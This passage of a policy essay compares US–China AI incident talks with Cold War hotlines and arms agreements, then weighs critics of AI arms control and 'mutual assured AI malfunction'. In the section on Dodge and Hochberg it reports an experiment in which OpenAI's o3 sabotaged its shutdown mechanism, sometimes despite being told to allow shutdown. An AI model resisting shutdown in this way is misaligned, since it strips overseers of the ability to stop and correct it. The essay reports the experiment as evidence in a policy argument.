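Some of the people who signed the Beijing statement are closer to the government than ordinary academics are. Fu spent her career in diplomacy, Xue has led a government committee of experts on AI, and the Beijing Academy of AI has state support. These signatories may pass ideas to officials and show foreigners what officials will tolerate. Su and Jia, and Ding and Jiang, had public research grants, but such grants are common in China and do not make their conclusions government policy. None of these scholars writes for the People's Liberation Army, which would have to carry out any limit on military AI.

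Translation can also mislead foreign readers. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, translated Wu's article, which urges China to be more open and to prepare for talks. Ding and Jiang, writing in Chinese for a Chinese journal, recommended stronger military AI, and Su and Jia, also writing in Chinese, rejected the nuclear analogy altogether. A few articles can't show which view is most common, but Americans who rely on translations may read a disproportionate number of scholars interested in talking to Americans. People who attend international safety meetings are an even more narrowly selected group.

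## Do US–China talks on AI resemble the first Cold War steps?

The US–China talks on AI have much the same purpose as the first US–Soviet steps, to keep an accident or misunderstanding from starting a war. But Washington and Beijing have settled much less. The Cold War agreements specified who would contact whom and, in some cases, what they had to report. When the US and China announced a channel for AI incidents in September 2026, they published no rules on either point. The Cold War record gives little reason to expect such a channel to lead to limits on AI, though the channel may still be worth having.

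### The hotline of 1963

The hotline is the best-known confidence-building measure, meaning a step that lowers the risk of war without limiting weapons. During the Cuban missile crisis, staff on both sides had to encode, send, decode and translate each message between Kennedy and Khrushchev, which took hours. Khrushchev had his decision to withdraw the missiles read out on Moscow radio because that was quicker.

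According to *Hot Line Agreements*, a history from the Federation of American Scientists, the United States proposed better communications with the Soviet Union in April 1962, before the Cuban missile crisis. The Soviet Union made a similar proposal in July, but only as part of a plan for general disarmament. In December, after the crisis, the United States suggested setting up a link separately, and the two governments signed an agreement on 20 June 1963. The crisis probably helped to separate the idea from disarmament.

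The hotline carried typed messages, which Moscow wrote in Russian and Washington in English. Under the *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963), each government gave the other teleprinters and made the coding tapes for its own messages, so neither had to reveal the codes it used elsewhere. Each also had to keep its end working and deliver messages promptly to its leader. The memorandum reserved the link for emergencies without defining them, and it did not require either government to reply.

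During the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*. Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Kosygin, why American aircraft were flying towards the ship. Two days later Kosygin used the hotline to threaten military action unless Israel stopped its advance into Syria. Leaders can use a fast channel to make threats as well as to explain their actions, though a leader who receives a threat quickly at least has time to answer it.

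### The accidents agreement of 1971

American bombers carrying hydrogen bombs crashed in Spain in 1966 and in Greenland in 1968. Neither crash caused a nuclear explosion. But the Greenland crash was near a radar station for detecting Soviet missiles, and an explosion there could have looked like the start of an attack.

After the SALT talks opened in 1969, the delegations set up one working group on accidents and another on improving the hotline. Foreign Minister Gromyko, who had rejected the Baruch Plan 25 years earlier, signed both resulting agreements in Washington on 30 September 1971.

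The accidents agreement was much more specific than the hotline memorandum. Each government promised to maintain its own safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, and to notify the other of:

- any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear explosion and create a risk of war
- unidentified objects on its missile-warning system, or interference with that system, if these created such a risk
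- any planned missile launch that would go beyond its own territory in the other's direction

Either side could also ask for information about a suspicious event, but the agreement did not oblige the other to give it.

Two later false alarms suggest how hard such promises are to keep. Nobody is known to have called Washington during the one in 1983. Before the one in 1995, Norway had told Russia weeks in advance that it would launch a research rocket, but the Russian government did not get the notice to its radar operators.

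### The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships followed each other closely, pointed guns at each other and sometimes crossed in front of one another. The American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet ships on two successive days in May 1967. A year later a Soviet bomber flew low past an American aircraft carrier, then crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing the bomber's crew. Washington proposed talks about such incidents in 1968, and Moscow accepted in 1970.

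John Warner, the US secretary of the navy, and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, the commander of the Soviet navy, signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972. It required ships watching the other side to keep a safe distance, though the negotiators could not agree on a number. It also barred crews from simulating attacks on the other side's ships or shining searchlights at their bridges. The navies would report collisions to each other through their attachés in the two capitals and meet every year to review what had gone wrong.

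American officers reported fewer dangerous encounters afterwards. The yearly meetings were probably a major reason, because they were run by naval officers, who on both sides wanted to keep their crews alive. The meetings continued even when relations were bad in the early 1980s. But they could not prevent confrontations that a government wanted. In February 1988, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea to contest their right to be there.

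### Pugwash

Scientists had begun talking before most of these agreements existed. In July 1957, 22 scientists from ten countries met in Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia, after an appeal by Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein. Leo Szilard attended, as did Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, who had advised the Soviet delegation during the Baruch Plan talks, and Zhou Peiyuan of Peking University. The participants spoke for themselves, met in private and took what they learned back to their governments.

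At a Pugwash meeting in 1962, American and Soviet scientists proposed sealed, automatic earthquake detectors, which could monitor underground nuclear tests with fewer foreign inspectors. Khrushchev took up the idea in a letter to Kennedy that December, but the Americans still wanted more inspection visits than he would allow.

Pugwash may have had more influence on missile defence. From 1964 American participants argued that defences would provoke the other side into building more missiles. Most of their Soviet colleagues disagreed at first, as Kosygin did in 1967, but some were later persuaded and made the argument in Moscow. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista gives these scientists considerable credit for the ABM Treaty. Their influence is hard to separate from that of American officials, who were making the same case, or from the cost of building defences that might not work.

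AI has unofficial meetings similar to the Pugwash conferences, including the Beijing gathering that drew up red lines in 2024. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman, who has taken part in an unofficial US–China dialogue on AI and national security for seven years, discusses both countries' worries about AI-enabled cyber and biological attacks. But the Soviet scientists at Pugwash belonged to the state academy, and some of the Americans had advised presidents. Many of the people who know most about advanced AI work for competing companies, so they may have less freedom to speak and less influence over their governments.

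### Did small steps lead to limits?

Kennedy (1963) called the hotline "a limited but practical step forward" and hoped wider measures would follow. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed on the Partial Test Ban Treaty five weeks later, but they had been discussing a test ban since 1958, so the hotline cannot have contributed much to it.

The other dates don't show small steps leading to limits either. The accidents agreement came out of the SALT talks, which were already about limits. The naval agreement was signed at the same Moscow summit as SALT I and the ABM Treaty, one day before them. A better explanation is that leaders who wanted calmer relations pursued both kinds of agreement at once and finished the easier ones first.

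Between treaties, small steps such as the hotline could evidently survive without limits on weapons, but they did not produce those limits. The hotline was working from 1963, yet the Soviet Union built missiles rapidly for the rest of the decade. In July 1984, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to add fax machines to the hotline, eight months after the Soviet Union had walked out of talks on intermediate-range missiles.

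India and Pakistan offer an independent test of whether hotlines and similar steps lead to arms limits. They have had a military hotline since 1971 and agreed in 2005 to announce ballistic missile tests in advance. In 2007 they signed an agreement on nuclear accidents much like the US–Soviet one. They still have no agreed limits on their nuclear arsenals, which have grown.

Small steps did help in one way, by making a later treaty easier to run. In September 1987 Washington and Moscow agreed to set up centres for exchanging warnings, and after the INF Treaty came into force the following year, its notifications went through them. Staff who already exchange messages every day can start exchanging treaty data more easily. Similar centres for AI would make a treaty easier to run once leaders wanted one, but would not persuade them to want it.

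### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Biden and Xi met near San Francisco on 15 November 2023, a month after Kissinger and Allison had urged them to discuss AI in private. They agreed that their officials would hold talks on the risks of advanced AI. They also restored military contacts, which China had cut the year before to protest US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan.

American and Chinese officials held one session on AI, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on technology. The officials issued no joint statement and did not meet again before Biden left office. The two countries' leaders made more progress that November in Lima, where they agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments recorded this agreement in their written accounts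 of the meeting.

The talks resumed under Donald Trump. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that the two governments agreed to a new round at a summit in Beijing in May. The former American officials he interviewed thought talks would show Washington how far China had got with AI and where it was vulnerable. That argument may help win over sceptics in Washington, but it gives Beijing a reason to send people who will reveal very little.

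According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), the two countries held the talks in September during trade negotiations in the United States. Xi then visited Washington, and on 25 September the White House announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) (roughly, "US and China agree on a communication channel for AI incidents") notes that the White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents it would cover or what each side would share.

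The two governments use different names for the talks. Washington calls them the "U.S.–China Super Intelligence Dialogue" because Trump prefers that term for AI in general. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) quotes a Chinese spokesman calling them an "inter-governmental dialogue on AI". China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, but did not adopt it. The difference matters little as long as both sides mean the same systems. If the American term ended up in a written agreement, negotiators would have to make clear that it also covered ordinary AI agents, since the July attack on Hugging Face did not involve a superintelligence.

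#### Since September

Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, who leads the US side in the talks, described the plan on 10 November. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that the two sides would promptly warn each other about serious incidents and compare ways of testing advanced models before release. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* adds that Bessent had mentioned uncontrollable agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups as possible subjects.

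Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, Bessent said the next day that they had agreed AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". That would go well beyond the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but the evidence for it is thinner. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the meeting included the agreement, and Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua's vaguer version, that the two countries should keep AI under human control.

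Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* (roughly, "An algorithm must not decide over life and death") raises the main question, which even Bessent's version leaves open: whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm each strike. Under the looser reading, a person could approve a list of a thousand targets and leave the rest to software. The nearest Cold War counterpart is the 1971 promise to maintain safeguards against unauthorised use, which each government also kept in its own way and without inspection.

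It is unclear whether the exchange due by November took place. United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (roughly, "The China–US AI dialogue takes the stage") reported that the two sides had confirmed 27 November as the date, under the trade consultations Bessent runs with Vice Premier He Lifeng. The presidents had discussed AI in Shenzhen eight days earlier, but that was not the working session their governments had promised.

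The two armed forces, by contrast, certainly met. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports talks on crisis communications in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and on unsafe encounters at sea in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November. The Shanghai group operates under a 1998 agreement. Much like the US–Soviet naval agreement, it provides for meetings, but it contains no rules of conduct. The two governments added voluntary rules in 2014. They are now working on a memorandum on accident prevention, but disagreements within the Trump administration have slowed it.

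### Who may call whom, and must anyone answer?

| | Who contacts whom | About what | Duty to warn or reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline (1963) | Leader to leader | Any emergency | Each side must deliver messages promptly to its leader; no duty to reply |
| Accidents agreement (1971) | Government to government, by hotline if urgent | Listed nuclear incidents, warning-system alarms and missile launches | Must give notice; either side may ask questions, with no stated duty to answer |
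| Incidents at Sea Agreement (1972) | Ship to ship by signal, and navy to navy through attachés | Dangerous manoeuvres, collisions and other incidents | Must share information on incidents and meet every year |
| AI incident channel (2026) | Not announced | "Serious incidents", not yet defined | Bessent expects prompt warnings; no published duty |

The AI channel's purpose is closer to that of the 1971 agreement than to that of a hotline, though people often call it one. The two presidents can already telephone each other, but their governments have no agreed list of events that each must report to the other even when it would prefer to stay silent.

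Such a list would be harder to write for AI. A nuclear explosion is easy to recognise, whereas hackers attack companies' computers every day. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, suggests a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other online systems. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects a higher threshold, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's trigger would cover many minor break-ins, but with Chan's, a government might not be warned until people had been hurt.

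Chinese negotiators seem to have thought about these details. Wallstreetcn's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* (roughly, "What will China and the US discuss in November's AI dialogue?") reprints a commentary from Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, which draws on people close to the talks. The commentary calls for agreement on which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what should happen to a government that fails to report. None of the three Cold War agreements set penalties, so a channel on those terms would be stricter than they were. However, the commentary is not a negotiating position, and Beijing has published no such proposal.

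#### When the government doesn't know

The 1971 agreement also relied on armed forces that controlled their own weapons. Washington would normally know at once if one of its bombers crashed. A private company may learn of an AI accident before the government does, or nobody may notice it for days.

Suppose an American company's agent breaks into a Chinese hospital's computers, and the company discovers it six days later, about as long as OpenAI took to find its agents in July. By then Chinese investigators may have traced the attack to American servers and concluded that it was deliberate. The US government could not have warned Beijing, because it did not know about the attack. This is why Triolo thinks both countries first need rules that make their own companies report serious incidents. Beijing would also need the right to ask what had happened, as either side could under the 1971 agreement,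 and Washington would need the power to get a quick answer from the company.

Beijing would then have to decide whether to believe the answer, since a government that had attacked the hospital on purpose would also call it an accident. The agent's logs would be the best evidence, but sharing them might reveal how the company's systems work, a small version of the transparency–security trade-off. Triolo expects the channel's survival in tense periods to depend on how well it protects sensitive information. The coding tapes of 1963 solved a much easier problem, because the two governments only had to protect the messages, not what the messages were about.

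#### When nobody picks up

China's record with existing hotlines is a stronger reason for doubt. After a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane in April 2001, American officials spent hours trying to reach anyone in Beijing who would talk to them. China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. Beijing has also suspended talks as punishment over Taiwan, stopping military contacts in 2022 and nuclear arms control talks in July 2024.

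Chinese officials have a reason to be wary of hotlines and safety rules. If these make close encounters less risky, American ships and aircraft can operate more freely near China's coast, so some uncertainty may suit the weaker side. The Soviet Union needed such uncertainty less by 1972, when its own navy was operating worldwide.

This reasoning may apply less to AI. An American AI agent out of control in Chinese computers would endanger China even if Beijing ignored calls from Washington, and a Chinese agent could do the same in the United States. Beijing therefore has more to gain from a channel for AI than from one that mainly makes American patrols safer.

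The AI talks have a different weakness because they are part of the trade negotiations. That gives them powerful sponsors in Bessent and He, but a quarrel over tariffs or chips could stop them. The trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, Washington tightened its rules on Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips. The American and Soviet navies kept meeting when other talks collapsed, partly because their officers had their own channel. The AI talks would probably last longer if the two governments gave them to technical staff who could keep meeting in the same way.

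There is little sign that either government sees the channel as the start of negotiations on limits. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen, Trump spoke against any global regulation that might control or stifle AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety. Chris McGuire, a former official on the US National Security Council, told a panel that September's modest results might be close to the most the relationship would allow, because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up. Abiri (2026), in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (roughly, "What should the US–China AI dialogue discuss next?"), wants the two governments to next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Such requirements would still not limit how capable systems may become, but they would apply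 before an accident, whereas the incident channel is useful only after one.

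## What do opponents of AI arms control take from the same history?

Some opponents of AI arms control conclude from the Cold War that treaties cannot restrain an enemy, and that the United States should therefore try to win the AI race. Others think threats kept the peace better than treaties did, and that the United States and China could deter each other from building superintelligence.

### Colin Gray's paradox

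The case against treaties owes most to Colin Gray, a British-American strategist who wrote *House of Cards: Why Arms Control Must Fail* (1992). Sibylle Bauer, in a study of conventional arms control after the Cold War, sums up his paradox by saying that arms control is "impossible when needed and not necessary when possible". Trachtenberg, a former Pentagon official, points out in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (2025) that Britain and France could destroy American cities, but the United States neither wants nor needs a treaty to limit their weapons. It would like to limit Russian and Chinese weapons, but Trachtenberg thinks Moscow and Beijing are arming to displace the United States as the leading power, so they will refuse any limit that gets in their way.

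Gray's argument depends on what causes an arms race. If each side builds mainly because the other does, a treaty can break the cycle. Paul Warnke, who later ran arms control for President Jimmy Carter, took this view and compared the superpowers to two "apes on a treadmill", according to the Arms Control Association's *The Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate in Foreign Policy*. Gray thought the hostility came first and the weapons followed. In *Understanding the Arms Race*, Gray (1982) traced the rivalry to geopolitics and ideology. He argued that Soviet weapons programmes followed the country's five-year economic plans and responded more to the overall level of American spending than to particular American weapons.

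His evidence came from the 1970s. He wrote that SALT had only recorded the existing nuclear balance, and that the ABM Treaty suited Moscow because it closed off a competition in which the Soviet Union was nearly ten years behind. Trachtenberg adds that American officials expected the treaty to discourage the Soviet Union from building large offensive forces, but the greatest build-up of Soviet weapons for attacking American forces came afterwards.

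If Gray was right, a ceiling on AI training would not end the contest between the United States and China, and each would look for an advantage the ceiling did not cover. The United States and the Soviet Union did this after SALT I by putting more warheads on each missile.

But two governments that want to defeat each other can still both want to avoid a war or a large expense. On 8 May 1972 Nixon announced that American forces were mining North Vietnam's harbours, which Soviet ships were using. Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev still received him in Moscow two weeks later and signed SALT I and the ABM Treaty. In the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which is still in force, the two superpowers and ten other countries banned military bases in Antarctica and let each other inspect any station there.

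Gray could answer that neither superpower much wanted a base in Antarctica. But if he treats every lasting treaty as one that nobody needed, no evidence could count against him. A more useful test is whether a treaty made hostile governments do something they probably would not have done without it. New START passes this test, since Russia and the United States kept cutting their forces to its limits after Russia seized Crimea. The paradox is more accurate as a description of a tendency, because the deepest cuts did come when the Cold War was ending.

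Gray's ideas have had influence in Washington. He and Keith Payne founded the National Institute for Public Policy, a Virginia think tank where Trachtenberg now works. Payne (2020) notes in *On Deterrence, Defense and Arms Control* that Gray was the only academic quoted in both the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review and the 2019 Missile Defense Review, two statements of US policy.

In *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, Dodge (2026), another scholar at the institute, extends his argument to a century of treaties. She lists five American "fallacies", including the beliefs that negotiating improves relations, that rivals will copy American restraint and that they will keep their promises. Against the belief that rivals will copy restraint, she points out that China greatly expanded its nuclear forces while the United States delayed modernising its own. She also notes that the United States signed a new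 treaty with Russia to reduce offensive forces in 2002, the same year it left the ABM Treaty, although many people had expected a build-up.

She is right that restraint by itself often goes unanswered. But Russia also responded to the American withdrawal by announcing, the day after it took effect, that it no longer felt bound by START II, a 1993 treaty that would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles. In 2018 Vladimir Putin presented several new nuclear weapons as an answer to American missile defences. He may have wanted them anyway, so neither side can prove much from this episode.

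Trachtenberg objects to negotiations with rivals because he thinks the United States tends to delay or cancel whatever programmes are under discussion. He does not object to other talks, so he could accept a US–China channel for AI incidents as long as the two governments did not use it to bargain over limits.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention when it opened for signature in 1972. Within about two years Soviet leaders had set up Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to make medicines and vaccines but secretly developed biological weapons alongside the army's own laboratories. The whole programme came to employ tens of thousands of people, who worked on smallpox and on antibiotic-resistant plague and anthrax.

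In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States voiced its suspicions the following year but could not prove them, and some American scientists found the Soviet story plausible. Western governments learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak.

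The Soviet biological weapons programme is the standard case of cheating on arms control. The United States destroyed its biological weapons while the Soviet Union enlarged its arsenal, and even a fatal accident did not expose the programme. A member of the Biological Weapons Convention that suspected cheating could complain to the Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. Baruch had warned against such a veto in 1946. AI research shares some of the features that made the programme easy to hide, since permitted and forbidden work can use the same equipment and look much the same from outside.

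The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, so its failure is better evidence against promises that nobody verifies than against treaties in general. It also wasn't the reason the United States gave up biological weapons, since Nixon had renounced them three years earlier for his own reasons.

Where the superpowers could watch each other, cheating was on a smaller scale and they detected it sooner. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large radar station under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outwards, so that neither side could use them to guide a nationwide missile defence. The Soviet government denied the violation for six years, then admitted it and dismantled the station.

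The INF Treaty is a harder case for supporters of arms control. Its inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided, and American officials believe Russia began testing a banned missile later that decade. They accused Russia publicly in 2014. Russia denied the accusation and kept the missile, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. The United States had detected the violation but could not make Russia stop. Inspectors can give a government a reason to act, but the government still has to decide what to do, and opponents of arms control are right that governments often do very little.

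A data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips, built in violation of an AI treaty, would be hard to hide, like the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk. A small team working on better algorithms would be easier to conceal, more like Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme.

### Applying the argument to China

*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026), by Dodge and Michael Hochberg, a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies, applies Gray's reasoning to AI. They argue that China wants international rules on AI because it intends to break them, knowing that American courts will make American companies obey. They add that China is behind in leading AI models and the chips to run them, so it gains if everyone else slows down.

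Opponents cite Germany after the First World War, when the other powers knew it was breaking the Treaty of Versailles but lacked the will to stop it. The example supports their point about enforcement, but the victors had imposed that treaty on a defeated country. Either Washington or Beijing could refuse an AI agreement.

Dodge and Hochberg also think it is a mistake to treat AI as a weapon, because the same model can write a legal brief or a fraudulent email, and inspectors would have nothing to count. They want the United States to act alone, or with allies, to deny China, Russia, Iran and North Korea the chips, chipmaking tools, cloud computing access, software and skilled people that AI depends on. They cite estimates that these controls could work for five to ten years, and say American companies should meanwhile move "as quickly as possible".

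Opponents report that Singapore charged three men in February 2025 over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and that at least 11 Chinese organisations had looked for ways to use such chips through cloud services. They use these cases to argue that nobody could enforce a treaty, but smuggling weakens the case for export controls too. An agreement would at least oblige China to help track the chips, while a blockade gives it a reason to help the smugglers.

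Dodge and Hochberg's account of Beijing's motives also fits poorly with what China has proposed. If China wanted a limit on compute to hold back American laboratories, it would presumably ask for one, but it hasn't. It has mostly asked for access to technology. Dodge and Hochberg have a stronger case when they warn about such access, recalling that Atoms for Peace helped some countries' weapons programmes.

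The call for speed is hardest to reconcile with Dodge and Hochberg's own description of the danger. They cite an experiment by Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged the program meant to shut it down in 79 of 100 runs, and still did so in 7 of 100 when the researchers had told it to allow the shutdown. Dodge and Hochberg conclude that AI systems are developing "a mind of their own". They disclose that Claude, an AI model, wrote most of this part of the article and that they edited it. Gray's argument assumes that weapons are dangerous because of the governments that own them. If an AI system can resist its owner, part of the danger comes from the technology itself, and the United States would still face that danger if it won the race.

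### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) accept that AI is dangerous and propose to hold it back with threats. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

The first state to build superintelligence might dominate all the others, or lose control of its system and endanger them. Its rivals could not accept either outcome, so they would try to disable the project before it was finished. They might begin with secret sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb data centres. A government that expected this would have little to gain from racing. Since the United States and China could each disable the other's project, both would hold back.

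Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, defend deterrence partly as a prediction. They argue that any superpower would act to stop a rival from turning a lead in AI into permanent dominance, whatever anyone thought of sabotage, so the task is to make that reaction predictable enough to deter the attempt.

From mutual assured destruction they take the idea that neither side races for victory if both know the other can deny it to them. The two threats work differently, though:

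| | Mutual assured destruction | Mutual assured AI malfunction |
|---|---|---|
| What each side must not do | Launch a nuclear attack | Come close to AI that could dominate its rivals |
| What the other threatens | To destroy the attacker's country | To disable the project, with wider attacks if that fails |
| When it acts | After the attack | Before the project succeeds |
| What it has to know | That nuclear weapons have hit it or are on their way | How close a secret project is to success |

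Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, thinks MAIM lacks what made nuclear deterrence effective, because nobody has clearly defined the forbidden step, rivals can see little of each other's work, and a government may not know who sabotaged its project. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) also argues that rivals' limited view of each other's work is a problem for deterrence.

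David Abecassis, who helped draft the treaty on superintelligence, makes a more detailed criticism in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025). Hendrycks has suggested that the forbidden step could be a fleet of thousands of AI systems doing AI research without people. Abecassis thinks this is far too late, since such a fleet might advance faster than a rival could respond. Laboratories also automate their research gradually, so there may be no obvious moment to act. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a state could use the threat of attack to demand inspections, but it would need inspections to know when to make the threat.

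Abecassis also doubts that sabotage can stop a project. Developers can return to a saved version of a model, and even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. If a project needs 24 months of work and a rival destroys three months' worth every six months, the project still finishes after 42 months. To stop it, the rival has to destroy work as fast as the developers do it. In exercises that Abecassis describes, people playing the American and Chinese governments often sabotaged each other, and both continued more slowly.

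That delay could still be useful. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that mutual deterrence would slow both sides down, whereas a race speeds them up. But they warn that if the projects became well protected against hackers, the only remaining threat would be missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable.

### The attack that never came

MAIM's Cold War precedents include preventive attack as well as mutual assured destruction, because it involves a state attacking a project before it succeeds. Several prominent people wanted the United States to threaten or carry out a preventive attack while it was the only nuclear power.

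General Groves wrote in January 1946 that if the United States were truly realistic, it would destroy an unreliable country's ability to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. In April 1948 Winston Churchill, then out of office, told the American ambassador in London that the West should order the Soviet Union out of Berlin and eastern Germany and threaten to destroy its cities if it refused.

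In the years after Hiroshima, Bertrand Russell argued that the United States and its allies should press the Soviet Union to accept an international authority over atomic energy, and should be ready to fight if it refused. He hoped the threat of war would be enough. He later denied having advocated this, but admitted it in a 1959 BBC interview, adding that nobody can make such a threat without being prepared for the other side to call the bluff.

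A shortage of bombs, a public tired of war, and bad intelligence kept the United States from launching a preventive war. In the summer of 1949 the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most probably have a bomb in mid-1953, but the first Soviet test came in August 1949. Officials who believed they had years to spare saw no need for such a desperate measure. When Truman's advisers reviewed American strategy in April 1950, they rejected preventive war. They expected that a nuclear attack would not make Moscow surrender, that Soviet forces could still overrun most of Europe and Asia, and that many Americans would find the attack repugnant.

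The United States did not attack the Soviet Union when it had no nuclear weapons, so an attack on a rival that has hundreds seems even less likely. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war over an activity that looks harmless, and they expect many officials to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But they do not rule out an attack, because American leaders risked nuclear war over Cuba and might do so again if a rival's AI systems were visibly and rapidly improving themselves.

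Supporters of MAIM can reply that sabotage need not lead to war, since Stuxnet damaged Iran's nuclear programme without starting one. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and neither did Iraq when Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981. After that attack, Iraq expanded its bomb programme in secret. A threatened government may hide its project instead of stopping it, which would make a system that depends on monitoring even less reliable.

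### Why deterrence needed agreements

Agreements helped keep mutual assured destruction stable. The superpowers limited missile defences in the ABM Treaty and agreed not to interfere with each other's satellites, so each could check whether the other was complying.

MAIM would need similar agreements, some of them awkward. A country that buried its data centres or made them impossible to hack would escape the threat of sabotage, much as a missile defence would have weakened the threat of retaliation. By the logic of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the United States and China should limit how well they protect their most advanced AI projects. But both also need to protect the models well enough to keep criminals and terrorists from stealing them.

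Abecassis would apply the ban much earlier, to making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in data centres, because rivals could see and interrupt these activities. The two governments would then have to agree on which factories and data centres to allow, how to count the chips and who could check.
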